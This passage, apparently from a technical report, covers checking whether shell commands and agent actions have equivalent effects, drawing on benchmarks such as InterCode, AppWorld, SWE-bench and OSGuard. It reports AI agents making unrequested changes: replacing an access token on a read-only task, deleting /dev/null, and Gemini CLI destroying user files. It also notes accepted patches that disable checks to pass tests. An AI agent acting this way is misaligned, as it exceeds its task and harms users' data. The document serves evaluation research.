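| 2: `python3 -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('backups')"` | The same four deletions | None | Same | Same |
| 3: `mv backups /tmp/old` | The same four deletions | `old` and three files added, with the hashes of the missing ones | Same | Different |
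| 4: `rm -r backup` | None | None | Different | Different |

The first verdict for the third variant is a false match. The measure of lost data is three files when the record covers only `project`, but zero when it also covers `/tmp`, because all three hashes appear there.

The fourth variant looks most like the seed but is the only one that differs from it under both observation sets. The fifth, `rm -r "$TARGET"`, can't have a single row because its changes depend on the variable's value.

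Many programs put temporary files in `/tmp`. If the tester includes it in the record, a variant that deletes the folder correctly but leaves a scratch file in `/tmp` would fail unless the tester adds a rule for such files. Every other place the tester adds to the record creates the same problem.

### Checking that nothing else changed

A comparison can check whether the variant made all of the seed's changes, or whether it made those changes and no others. If the seed deletes only `backups`, the variant `rm -r backups report.txt` passes the first check but fails the second because it also deletes the report.

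Many benchmarks for agents use only the first kind of check. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents on business software by checking whether the requested result existed at the end, then audited the requests the agents had sent. In two of 200 tasks that each asked for one new record, agents working through a terminal created two. One of these runs still counted as a success because a matching record existed.

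In 9 of 465 tasks that only asked for information, the same agents sent requests to change something. In one task, the agent only had to read the access token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace it with a new one.

These rates are low, but the audit covered only the agents' requests and the platform's responses, so it would have missed any further changes that a request triggered inside the software. Bechard and colleagues also expect side effects to matter more in harder tasks than theirs, which involved one platform and one session at a time.

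*Agent-Diff* uses the stricter kind of check. Every change must either be required by the task or affect only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. Any other change gives the task a score of zero, even if the agent did everything else correctly.

To test for functional equivalence, the tester needs the strict version, in which every change in one record has a counterpart in the other. It will produce more false mismatches at first, but each exception goes on a list that somebody can review. A check for only the wanted changes ignores all others without anyone having decided to ignore them.

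### Replaying 71 failed runs

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows how much the verdict can depend on what the comparison includes. The study uses AppWorld, a simulated environment where agents write code to operate apps such as a phone, an email service and a music player. Liu and Lu took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by GPT-4o, an older model. They executed the archived code again without a model and checked whether it gave the same result.

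Some of the apps use random numbers, so Liu and Lu replayed each run in two ways. The first followed the declared settings and initialised the random number generator once at the start. The second reset the generator to the same value before every step. They tried each way twice in a fresh process, for 284 attempts in total, and counted a match only if both attempts matched.

The strictest comparison covered the printed output, the changes to 12 databases, and the benchmark's verdict, including how many of its tests passed and failed. Liu and Lu then dropped parts of it:

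| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Under the strictest comparison, 25 of the 29 mismatches with the declared settings came from printed text about when a login token expires, so the apparently large effect of resetting the generator may mostly reflect that text. When Liu and Lu let the code run to the end despite the mismatch, 24 of those 25 runs reproduced the archived database changes and verdict, so these were false mismatches for a tester who cares only about the stored data. The other run hit its resource limits under both settings, so its final state is unknown.

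The replay used fixed code, but a live agent reads the output and might act differently if it changed, so the text may sometimes matter.

In the other four mismatches, the printed output and verdicts matched the archive but the database changes did not, so comparing only output and verdicts would have missed them. To check whether row order explained the difference, Liu and Lu sorted the rows of every table and hashed the contents. The phone app's tables, including those for users and text messages, still differed between the two settings. Each setting reproduced its own hashes in the second attempt, which rules out ordinary noise.

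The time of recording also mattered. When Liu and Lu exported the database changes after the benchmark's grader had run, strict matches fell from 42 to 35 under the first setting and from 68 to 58 under the second. The grader had changed which copy of the database the export function read, although the stored data was the same. Exporting from the original copy corrected all ten affected runs under the second setting. Command comparisons avoid this problem by using the read-only copy made at the end of each run.

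### Matching records with different futures

One AppWorld run, with 65 steps and 1,365 requests to the apps, passed every check under both settings. Its output, database changes and verdict matched the archive, and the table rows were the same in both replays. The state of the random number generator differed, but it was not part of the comparison.

Liu and Lu then sent the same request in both replays, asking the music app to email a password-reset code to a particular address. Both replays returned the same successful response, but afterwards the stored data for the music app's user and for the email account differed between the replays. This happened in both repetitions. When they set the generator to the same value in both replays just before the request, the difference disappeared.

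This difference is harmless because a user would have no reason to prefer one random code over another. In a second test on the same pair of replays, the difference mattered more in practice. The run logs in to an app repeatedly, and it received 20 different login tokens under the declared settings but the same token every time with the generator reset before each step.

Liu and Lu added code that logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first one. Under the declared settings, the first token still worked, and the code used it to create a playlist. With the resets, the first token was also the latest one, so logging out cancelled it and the app refused the request. AppWorld keeps cancelled tokens in memory, not in the database, so a comparison of database rows can't show them.

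Liu and Lu chose this pair to explain a mechanism, and the study covers one old version of AppWorld and one model, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur. They found no discrepancies in 12 runs from BFCL, but they built an example there by copying the simulated file system without the current directory. The copy passed the check of the visible state, but the next `touch` command, which creates an empty file, put the file in the top directory instead of the intended folder.

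The snapshots in *CAREFUL-BENCH* include the current directory but leave out random number generators because they add noise. This makes sense for finding out which functions change data, but it would have hidden the difference between the two AppWorld replays. A tester can save the generator's state separately, ignore it in the main comparison, and check it if two matching actions later behave differently. This is rarely necessary for `rm` or `find`, because these programs keep nothing in memory after they exit. It matters more for tools and services that keep running between an agent's actions.

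## How accurate execution-based comparison has been

Researchers have measured false matches and false mismatches most directly when grading translations of English requests into shell commands. The main measurement dates from 2025, and two older systems led up to it.

### From scoring text to running commands

The organisers of the 2020 NLC2CMD contest considered grading commands by running them. Agarwal and colleagues write that this would fix many faults of the existing scores but take considerable effort. Grading this way needs a sandbox where commands run reproducibly, test files suited to each command, and a way to compare side effects. The contest also ignored arguments such as file names, so many entries would have been too incomplete to run.

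They scored the text instead. When each command uses a single utility, the score at full confidence is −1 if the utilities differ. Otherwise it is

*½ × (1 + (2 × shared options − distinct options) / larger number of options),*

where the distinct options are all those that appear in either command. With `rm -r backups` as the reference, the misspelled `rm -r backup` has the same utility and the same option, so it gets the maximum score of 1. `find backups -delete`, which really does delete the folder, gets −1.

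Three years later, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, ran the model's command and the reference command in identical containers. They listed the files that each had added, changed or deleted, compared hashes of the files that both had altered, and measured how many words the printed outputs shared. The score combines the three parts:

*0.34 × output similarity + 0.33 × (1 − erf(m)) + 0.33 × c.*

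Here *m* is the number of file changes that only one command made, and *c* is the share of files with matching contents among those both commands changed. The error function erf rises quickly from 0 towards 1, so even one unmatched change removes most of the second part.

Suppose the reference is `rm -r backups` and the model's command is `true`, which does nothing. Neither prints anything, so the first part is 0.34. Three deletions are missing, so the second part is almost 0. The formula sets *c* to 1 because the commands altered no file in common, which brings the total to 0.67. InterCode counts a task as solved only at a score of 1, so this doesn't affect its success rates, but a tester who accepted any score above 0.5 would accept `true`.

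InterCode also detects changes with Git, which doesn't record empty folders or most file permissions. It would therefore normally miss the effect of `chmod 600 report.txt`, which stops other users from reading the report.

### The 2025 measurement

Westenfelder and colleagues tested several methods on the same 600 pairs of commands. They had two different commands for each of 300 tasks, which gave 300 equivalent pairs. They made 300 non-equivalent pairs by shifting the column of second commands down ten rows, which paired each first command with a command for a different task.

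*Precision* is the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent, and *recall* is the share of equivalent pairs that the method accepts. The last two columns below are calculated from precision and recall, so they are approximate.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Equivalent pairs accepted, of 300 | Non-equivalent pairs accepted, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLC2CMD score, text only | 0.98 | 0.20 | 60 | 1 |
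| GPT-4 reading the commands | 1.00 | 0.51 | 153 | 0 |
| Embeddings of the commands | 0.84 | 0.88 | 264 | 50 |
| Execution, word-based output matching | 0.99 | 0.65 | 195 | 2 |
| Execution, embeddings of the output | 0.97 | 0.83 | 249 | 8 |
| Execution, GPT-4 judging the output | 0.99 | 0.91 | 273 | 3 |

InterCode used word-based matching for printed output, which gives rare words more weight than common ones. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

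For GPT-4, a model from 2023, execution mainly improved recall. Given only the commands, it accepted no non-equivalent pairs but missed about half of the equivalent ones. When it was also given the commands' output, it found about 120 more equivalent pairs and accepted about three false matches. Accuracy also depended on the model used as judge. With the same information, Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, reached a precision of only 0.88 and a recall of 0.74.

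The best method was right on 95% of the pairs in a test where exactly half the pairs are equivalent. This figure is an accuracy, although the paper's abstract calls it "95% confidence".

### Printed output is only part of an effect

In this test, the judge was given the task, the two commands and their printed output, but no list of changed files, processes or network requests. `rm -r backups` and `true` both print nothing, so running them would have given the judge no new information about the pair. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well comparing file, process or network changes would work. Such a comparison should do better on deletions, because it records which files are missing.

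The judge was also prompted to return "true" if the second command accomplished the task, which is a narrower test than whether two effects are the same. During other tests, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to remove all empty folders below a directory. Its command did that, then deleted `/dev/null`, a special file that programs use to discard output. This damaged the container, and the benchmark had to create a new one. A judge that checks only whether the folders are gone could accept this command.

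### Errors in the reference examples

Before building their test, Westenfelder and colleagues checked all 224 examples in InterCode by hand and found problems in 113 of them. Eleven were duplicates. The other 102 had at least one of three faults, and some had several:

- In 67, the reference command did not accomplish the task or did not run.
- In 57, the request was impossible or left out necessary information.
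- In 32, the container lacked something the command needed, such as a file or a utility.

InterCode's developers tested their set-up by submitting each reference command as if a model had written it and confirming that it got full marks. This is a useful check on the scoring, but a wrong reference command would also pass because it is compared with itself.

The team found a faulty reset script in InterCode that let the file systems of the two containers become different. InterCode resets its containers with Git, which has the general weakness that it can't restore an empty folder it never recorded.

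Correcting the examples and writing new ones took more than 100 hours. Seed actions need the same kind of check, because a seed that fails in the sandbox will match every variant that also fails.

### Base rates

Almost any method could tell apart the non-equivalent pairs in this test. For example, a command that prints disk usage might be paired with one that lists the logged-in users. A generator meant to imitate a seed produces near misses such as `rm -r backup`, so the false-match rate could be much higher for its output.

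The best method accepted about 1% of non-equivalent pairs and 91% of equivalent ones. Even with this low false-match rate, a larger share of the accepted variants can be wrong when few variants are faithful. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 variants, of which 100 have the same effect as their seed. The comparison would accept 91 of those 100 and about 9 of the other 900, so about 9% of the accepted variants would be wrong.

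In general, if *q* is the share of variants that are equivalent, *r* the recall and *f* the false-match rate, then

*precision = rq / (rq + f(1 − q)).*

With a recall of 91%, this gives:

| Variants that are equivalent | Precision if *f* = 1% | Precision if *f* = 3% | Precision if *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 77% | 50% |
| 50% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The middle column is plausible even for pairs as easy as these, because three errors in 300 pairs are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%. The last column is a guess at the results for harder pairs.

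A developer can estimate *q* by checking a random sample of variants by hand. If most variants are faithful, false matches matter less, and the larger loss is the 9% of faithful variants that the comparison rejects.

### Newer models reading code

Language models have improved since GPT-4, and some can now recognise near misses from the text alone. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five small edits to short Python programs. Some edits, such as renaming a variable, preserved the program's behaviour, while others, such as swapping plus and minus signs, changed it. On 4,500 pairs, half of them equivalent, Qwen3-235B was right 99.69% of the time, making about 14 errors.

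Accuracy depended heavily on the model and the prompt. When Qwen3-235B was not told to reason step by step, its accuracy was 88%, and it fell from 98% with one edit to 79% with five. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, reached only 55%, mostly because it judged nearly every pair non-equivalent. It recognised 99% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 12% of the equivalent ones.

These near misses were also the easier ones to detect, because Saghatchian and colleagues kept a behaviour-changing edit only if it made the program fail at least one test.

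Programs written by different people are harder to compare. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) used solutions to programming-contest problems, treating two accepted solutions as equivalent and an accepted and a rejected one as non-equivalent. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of nine models, recognised 83% of the equivalent C++ pairs and wrongly accepted 17% of the non-equivalent ones. With the 1,000 variants from the earlier example, these rates would give 83 correct matches and 153 false ones.

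The share of non-equivalent pairs that o4-mini accepted rose with problem difficulty, from 5.5% at the easiest level to 33.3% at the hardest. It was also more likely to accept a non-equivalent pair when the two programs had a similar structure, which makes it less reliable for judging near misses. When the team ran 900 pairs three times each, the answer changed at least once for 18% of them.

They then gave 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly misjudged to two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both got 19 of these right, and all three models failed on 24. The team chose the pairs because o4-mini had failed on them, so the results don't measure the other two models' general error rates.

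A stronger model would probably do better on all of these tests. But unlike a command such as `rm -r "$TARGET"`, the test programs contain nearly everything that determines their output, apart from the input.

### Rules that compare only words

Some recent work still compares commands without running them. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compares the steps that coding agents take through a task. If earlier checks don't settle whether two terminal commands are equivalent, it treats them as equivalent when both belong to the same functional group, such as searching, and their *Jaccard similarity* is above 0.5. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the commands share, divided by the total number of distinct words across both.

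The commands `grep -r -i salary backups` and `grep -r -i salary backup` each search a folder for the word "salary". If the rule splits commands at spaces, they share four of their six distinct words, a similarity of 0.67, so they count as equivalent. But the first could print the invented salaries in `january.csv`, while the second fails because there is no folder named `backup`. This error may not matter much when describing an agent's general approach, because both commands are attempts to search, but it would make a safety label wrong if the label depends on whether the agent read the salaries.

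*SLMFix* (2025) scores a generated command by checking whether it contains the reference command's options with the same values. *Think Fast* (2026) has a language model read the task and both commands and give a score. A score of 0.7 or higher passes, and this includes commands that accomplish the same goal "with minor differences". That would be too lenient for a safety label if the minor difference is an extra deletion.

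Vo and Paulovicks (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, tested language models as judges of shell commands, using the results of running the commands as the correct answers. Trusting execution over a model's judgment is sensible, provided that the test environment is sound.

### Passing the same tests and still differing

The best evidence of how often actions that differ still produce matching results comes from software repair. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems in Python projects. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and the benchmark accepts it if it passes selected tests. Each problem also has a reference patch written by a human developer.

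In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) compared accepted patches from three agents with the developers' own patches. They had a language model write new tests that would pass with one patch and fail with the other, and these tests exposed a difference for 29.6% of the accepted patches. One agent's patch was supposed to stop a geometry function from wrongly rejecting coordinates as imaginary, but it switched the check off in the affected mode, so the function also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

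*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar figure with a different method. It used a language model to predict where two programs would differ, then ran both to check. Of 331 accepted patches from another agent, 94 (28.4%) behaved differently from the reference. Comparing return values would have missed one of these differences, in a patch to the web framework Django. Both versions return the same value, but the reference clears a whole cache, while the agent's version clears only the part for the default database.

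Both percentages are minimums, because neither method can find every difference. They are not error rates, because a differing patch can still be correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts behind the first study. It found 260 differing patches among 877, and its team inspected 77 of them by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on 51. So anywhere from 29% to 95% of the inspected patches could be wrong.

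For functional equivalence, though, the difference itself matters. These studies suggest that two actions that match on the starting states a tester chose could realistically still differ on others, as the bound for small samples also implies. Hidden differences are probably less common for simple file commands, since a patch to a large project can affect far more behaviour than `find backups -delete` can.

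The same problem affects the benchmarks used to grade equivalence judges. Kachroo and colleagues also examined 1,200 pairs from EquiBench, a collection of program pairs with published labels. They found that 216 pairs labelled equivalent produce different outputs on some input. In the part of EquiBench made up of independently written solutions, 111 of the 200 pairs labelled equivalent do so.

That part has 400 pairs, so a judge that got every pair right would agree with only 72% of the published labels. Sun and colleagues report that o4-mini agreed with 82%. If both teams count the same inputs as valid, o4-mini must have agreed with at least 39 wrong labels. Sun and colleagues' own benchmark has a similar weakness, because it also treats two solutions as equivalent when both pass the available tests. They closely examined 72 apparent errors and found that 17 were problems with the benchmark's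 answers.

### A harder test for the comparison itself

*QuoteBench* (2026), a set of shell tasks graded by their final state, shows how to build a more demanding test of a checking program. Its developers deliberately damage a correct final state by deleting or altering a required file, adding one that shouldn't be there, restoring one that should have been deleted, or changing only the Git history. The checking program should reject every damaged state.

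Such a test is much closer to the problem of near misses than pairs of unrelated commands are. It also makes the checker look at the state. This is necessary because between 23.4% and 47.0% of the benchmark's failed runs returned an exit code of zero, which signals success, but left the wrong state behind.

A tester can count false matches by preparing near misses, which are states that differ slightly from the correct result. For the seed `rm -r backups`, one of the folder's three files could survive, `report.txt` could be missing along with the folder, or the folder could have moved to `/tmp`. Any match with these states is false. If the comparison rejected all of 300 independently chosen near misses, the 95% upper bound on its false-match rate would be about 1% for near misses of that kind.

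## Effects that depend on the environment or escape the record

A comparison can reject every near miss in a prepared set and still accept a variant that does something different on a user's computer. Sometimes the records of both runs are complete and correct, but one of the actions would behave differently on another machine. In other cases, the actions had different effects in the sandbox that the recorder missed.

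A tester who finds a false match can tell which kind it is by asking whether a complete record of the same two runs, including every byte and message, would have shown a difference. If so, the observation set *O* was too small. If not, the tested starting states left out part of *S*. Each kind needs its own remedy, because testing more starting states won't reveal an email that nobody records, and even a complete record of one run won't show what the command does in another folder.

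### What an action can depend on

Even short file commands depend on things outside their text:

- **Other files.** A shell log by zeitounator (2023) shows a `mv` command with a wildcard that renames a file when the pattern matches one file. When it matches two, the same command stops with an error.
- **User rights.** `sudo rm -r backups` runs `rm` as administrator. It matches the seed if the user may do this without a password, and otherwise it deletes nothing.
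- **Software versions.** Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, offers a version of `mv` written in the programming language Rust. It accepts the option `-g`, which shows a progress bar. The more common version from GNU, the project behind the standard file utilities on most Linux systems, doesn't have this option, so `mv -g a b` fails there.
- **Variables.** `mv --backup a b` keeps a copy of any file it replaces. But if the variable `VERSION_CONTROL` is set to `none` or `off`, GNU's `mv` never makes the copy, even with `--backup`.
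- **Date and language.** `rm backups/$(date +%B | tr A-Z a-z).csv` deletes the file named after the current month. In March it deletes `march.csv`, and in April it finds nothing to delete. On a computer set to German it finds nothing in March either, because it looks for `märz.csv`.
- **Reachable services.** A cleanup script that fetches its list of expired files from a company server deletes nothing when it can't reach the server.

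Some programs also behave differently when they detect that somebody is observing them.

### The fifth variant

These are some of the possible results of `rm -r "$TARGET"` in the `project` folder:

| Value of `TARGET` | What the command does | Compared with `rm -r backups` |
|---|---|---|
| `backups` | Deletes the folder and its three files | Same |
| Empty or not set | Prints an error and deletes nothing | Different |
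| `backups/january.csv` | Deletes one file | Different, with less harm |
| `report.txt` | Deletes the report | Different, and neither loss includes the other |
| `/home/dana/project` | Deletes the report along with the backups | Different, with at least the seed's harm |

The variant matches the seed only if `$TARGET` holds `backups` or another path to the same folder. A tester who knows what the generator intended will probably set it that way and get a match, which is correct for that state. But if the training set stores only the line `rm -r "$TARGET"`, later readers can't tell which row applies.

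The choice of value is more dangerous for environment variables that the sandbox sets automatically. In the home-directory deletions that Willison reported, the agent confused `$HOME` with a temporary directory. In many sandboxes, `$HOME` is a disposable directory with almost nothing in it, so the same deletion could look like a harmless cleanup in a comparison there.

The simplest repair is to set the variable within the action, as in `TARGET=backups; rm -r "$TARGET"`, so that the action no longer depends on what the variable held before. Without the semicolon, as in `TARGET=backups rm -r "$TARGET"`, the shell fills in the old value before it makes the assignment, and `rm` deletes whatever the old value named. The published explanation of the home-directory deletions doesn't include the commands, but this is one way to make that kind of mistake.

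Other dependencies are harder to move into the action. The action can set a variable or change to a particular directory, but it can't easily control which version of `mv` runs or what a remote server returns.

### Moving a file onto another

At least `$TARGET` makes it obvious that something is missing. In `mv a b` nothing looks incomplete, yet its effect depends on what `b` is. GNU's *Target directory* explains that `mv` normally treats its last argument specially if that argument is a directory or a symbolic link to one. Two options change this. With `-T`, `mv` never treats it specially, and with `-t` it insists on a directory. Suppose `a` is a file, and if `b` is a directory, it doesn't already contain anything called `a`:

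| What `b` is at the start | `mv a b` | `mv -T a b` | `mv -t b a` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has that name | Renames `a` to `b` | Renames `a` to `b` | Error |
| A file | Replaces `b`, whose old contents are lost | Replaces `b`, whose old contents are lost | Error |
| A directory | Moves the file to `b/a` | Error | Moves the file to `b/a` |
| A symbolic link to a directory | Moves the file into that directory | Replaces the link | Moves the file into that directory |

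In every row, `mv a b` matches exactly one of the other two commands, which never match each other. A tester who used a single starting state would therefore always find an "equivalent" for `mv a b`, but which command it was would depend only on the state they picked.

`mv a b` reports success in all four rows, so the exit code doesn't distinguish them. GNU warns that even a user who has just checked that `b` doesn't exist can't be sure where the file went, because another process may create a directory named `b` before `mv` runs.

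A widely reported loss of files may be an example of the case in the second row. In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move the contents of a folder into a new one. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Because the folder didn't exist, the Windows `move` command renamed each file to the folder's intended name. Each file overwrote the one before it, so only the last was left.

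This fits the mechanism, but there is little evidence that it happened this way. The explanation is Gupta's own, and a commenter on frontpage, a mirror of a discussion site, quotes his caveat that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and had written the analysis with the help of AI. The AI Incident Database entry, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, links to a record, described there as purported, of a PowerShell session, and `move` in PowerShell normally does not replace an existing file. So the explanation works only if the commands ran through the older Windows command interpreter, and even then only if the agent moved the files one at a time. Anyone can, however, reproduce the behaviour of `mv` on Linux with two scratch files.

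### Why no judge can rely on the text alone

If a command's effect depends on the system's state, even the best possible method that sees only the command must sometimes be wrong about the effect. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) proves this for commands to industrial controllers, the computers that run factory machines.

One of their commands is "Set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a sensor that detects when something interrupts a beam of light. The correct answer is to allow the command if the beam is clear and the other safety conditions hold, but to deny it if somebody's arm is in the beam.

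Let *σ(c, s)* be the correct answer for command *c* in state *s*, and suppose *σ(c, s₁) ≠ σ(c, s₂)* for two states *s₁* and *s₂*. A judge who sees only the command's text receives the same input in both states. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same input, that answer is wrong in at least one of them.

Guessing doesn't help. Suppose the judge gives the answer that is correct in *s₁* with probability *q*, and the other answer with probability 1 − *q*. The expected number of correct answers over the two states is

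*q + (1 − q) = 1,*

whatever *q* is. If the two guesses are independent, the chance of getting both right is *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 25%.

Taukoor and colleagues then tested four language models on 15 pairs of this kind, from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 pairs, the two states differ in a single value. A model scored a pair only if it answered correctly in both states. The models first saw only the command, then the command with the safety rules, and finally the command with the rules and the state:

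| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three successes without the state came from random variation. In each case, the model had given different answers to repeats of the same prompt.

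Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed all 50 test cases and Mistral Small denied all of them. Their accuracies were 34% and 66% only because 33 of the cases were unsafe. Accuracy alone would not have shown that neither model could distinguish the two states of any pair.

As a further check, the team swapped the two states in each pair, which also swapped the correct answers. Mistral Small then got 14 pairs right and Qwen got 11, so their answers followed the values in the state.

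These models are small, and a current one would probably score much higher with the state supplied, but the proof applies to every model, however good. The experiment is also limited because the team wrote the commands and most of the rules, and supplied every state value complete, correct and up to date. Nobody ran the commands on a real or simulated machine, so the scores measure how well the models judged the commands, not what the commands would have done.

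Running a command in a sandbox is a much better way to learn its effect in the tested state than reading it, but the result doesn't establish what the command does in other states. Suppose a tester runs `mv a b` from a snapshot where `b` is a directory. The record will be the same whether `b` is a directory or a file on the user's computer. For any state other than the snapshot, the tester still has to rely on the command's text and general knowledge of `mv`.

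### An unchanged request with a changed result

In databases, the missing information can be a *trigger*, which is stored code that runs automatically when somebody changes a table. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The request changes one value in one row. If the database has a suitable trigger, the same request also creates a notification, but the agent receives only the usual report of success.

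The team tested this on three public database tasks. They left the agent's request unchanged and added triggers that created an extra row, removed a required one or altered a value. A checker that read the requests accepted all 27 altered runs (nine cases, each run three times). The same checker caught all nine unapproved changes in a separate test where the request itself contained them, so its misses were not simply due to weakness. The team's system, EffectMatch, compared the resulting changes with the approved ones. It rejected all 27 altered runs and accepted all nine fault-free runs. Because the team planted the faults in tables that EffectMatch was set up to monitor, the test does not measure how well it detects faults elsewhere.

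A second experiment shows the same limit as the controller proof. The team prepared 38 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one with a hidden extra effect, and made everything visible before execution identical within each pair. Given only this information, GPT-5.6 Sol approved 8 of the 38 requests, so it let through 8 clean runs and stopped 30 altered ones. Approving more requests would have let through more of both, since a reviewer who lets through *x* clean runs can stop at most 38 − *x* altered ones. Checking the results after execution classified all 76 runs correctly.

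A trigger can cause either kind of miss. If the tester's copy of the database lacks the trigger, neither action fires it, so no recorder can capture its effects. If the copy has the trigger but the tester records only the invoice table, the trigger creates the notification but the record omits it. The tester therefore needs to copy the triggers as well as the rows, and to record every table that a trigger can change.

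### Effects that happen outside the record

Some effects occur after the sandbox's state has been recorded. Suppose a nightly job deletes files older than a number of days given in a settings file. An action that changes this number from 30 to 0 edits one line and finishes immediately, but the job doesn't delete the files until midnight. The record includes the changed setting but not the deletions. If the comparison counts only missing files, the action will appear equivalent to `true`, the command that does nothing.

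Effects can also be delayed within a single database operation, because some triggers run only when the database is about to make a group of changes permanent. A recorder that captures the state after the request returns but before these triggers run will miss their effects. EffectMatch therefore forces the triggers to run early, while it can still record and undo their changes.

Other effects happen on machines that the tester can't inspect. If an agent sends a payment request and the reply gets lost, the payment may or may not have gone through. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues add a third verdict, "indeterminate", to "exact" and "diverged". It applies whenever the system can't establish that its record is complete, even if everything in the record matches. Before running an action on a database, EffectMatch lists the routes by which the action could cause a lasting change, and runs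 it only if every route is either recorded or blocked. This precaution raised the median time for a small operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds, which would hardly matter in a job where each run takes seconds.

A tester can ask a remote service for its state after a request, but the response covers only what the tester asks for. In a test on GitHub, EffectMatch read back five fields of an issue, including its title and labels, and detected all 40 changes that the researchers had made to titles. But the researchers had made those changes separately from the agent's request, and reading a title back doesn't show who changed it. The five fields also wouldn't show any email that GitHub sent to people following the issue.

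Hidden state is a third cause. One example is AppWorld's random number generator, which made two matching replays behave differently later. Another is the counter a database uses to number new rows. In PostgreSQL, the database used in the trigger tests, undoing a change doesn't return the number it used. An action that creates an invoice and cancels it before the change becomes permanent leaves the same rows as one that does nothing, but the next invoice gets a different number. Most users wouldn't care about the gap in the numbering, but an accountant who has to explain it might.

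Disclosure is the hardest case because the harm occurs when somebody learns something, which happens outside the sandbox. The tester can only record what data left the sandbox and where it went. Planted data makes this easier. If the salaries in `january.csv` are unusual invented numbers, a program can search the printed output and every outgoing message for them. But the search finds only exact copies, so it would miss a message that discloses the average salary.

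### Changing the environment on purpose

Running both actions from more starting states can reveal effects that depend on the environment. But states drawn at random from a collection won't show that `mv a b` can destroy a file if no state in the collection has a file called `b`. A tester can instead change the starting state deliberately, for example by adding `b`.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) uses this approach to test agents that operate a desktop computer. The researchers took 40 tasks from an existing benchmark, kept the user's instructions word for word, and changed the environment so that careless work would do damage. This produced 45 new tasks, and an agent could still complete each one safely. One instruction is to copy `file1` into `dir1`, `dir2` and `dir3`. In the changed environment, `dir2` already holds a different file of that name, which a plain copy would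 overwrite.

The evaluation included only tasks that the agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete in the original environment. In the changed environment, the agent did what the user had asked in all 45 tasks, but in 17 of them (37.8%) it also caused damage that the added checks detected.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also had a second model review each action before it ran. The best reviewer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly overall, but did much worse on actions from the changed environments. Using it reduced the number of tasks with damage only from 17 to 15, and the number completed safely stayed at 28. The reviewer saved one task, stopped one that would have caused damage, and stopped one that had been going well. It could see the screen as well as the text of the action, but a screen shows only a small part of the state.

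The 37.8% is not an estimate of how often a fixed command changes its effect between machines. The agent could look at the new environment and choose different actions, and the environments were built to contain traps. For a tester, the list of traps is more useful than the rate. Several carry over to the `project` folder, where each one separates two commands that would otherwise match:

| Trap in *OSGuard* | The same trap in `project` | Commands that match without it and differ with it |
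|---|---|---|
| The destination already has a file of that name | `project` already contains a `march.csv` | `mv backups/march.csv .` and `mv --update=none backups/march.csv .` |
| A symbolic link leads out of the folder | `backups/april.csv` links to a file elsewhere | `cp -r backups saved` and `cp -rL backups saved` |
| The folder contains hidden files | `backups` contains `.notes` | `rm backups/*` and `find backups -type f -delete` |
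| The terminal starts in another directory | The shell starts in the home directory, one level up | `rm -r backups` and `rm -r ~/project/backups` |
| A file of secrets lies in the folder | `project` is under Git and contains an untracked `keys.txt` | `git add report.txt` and `git add .`, when only the report has changed |

In the first row, the plain command replaces the existing `march.csv`, and the other command leaves both files where they are. According to GNU's *mv*, skipping a file this way doesn't count as a failure, so the exit codes are the same too.

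The number of combinations is the main practical limit. Eight properties, such as user rights, date and language, with three values each give 3⁸ = 6,561 possible environments. Changing one property at a time needs only 17 environments, the normal one plus two for each property. For the job with 1,050 actions and two repeats, that comes to 35,700 runs, or about an hour and a half on 32 workers.

Changing one property at a time misses differences that appear only when two properties change together. For example, `mv a b` and `mv --backup a b` have the same effect if the normal environment has no file `b` and has `VERSION_CONTROL` set to `none`. Adding `b` alone reveals no difference because the variable disables backups, and clearing the variable alone reveals none because there is no file to back up. The commands differ only when the tester does both. Testing every pair of values at least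 once would catch this, and for eight properties with three values each it takes fewer than 20 environments. It could still miss a difference that depends on three properties.

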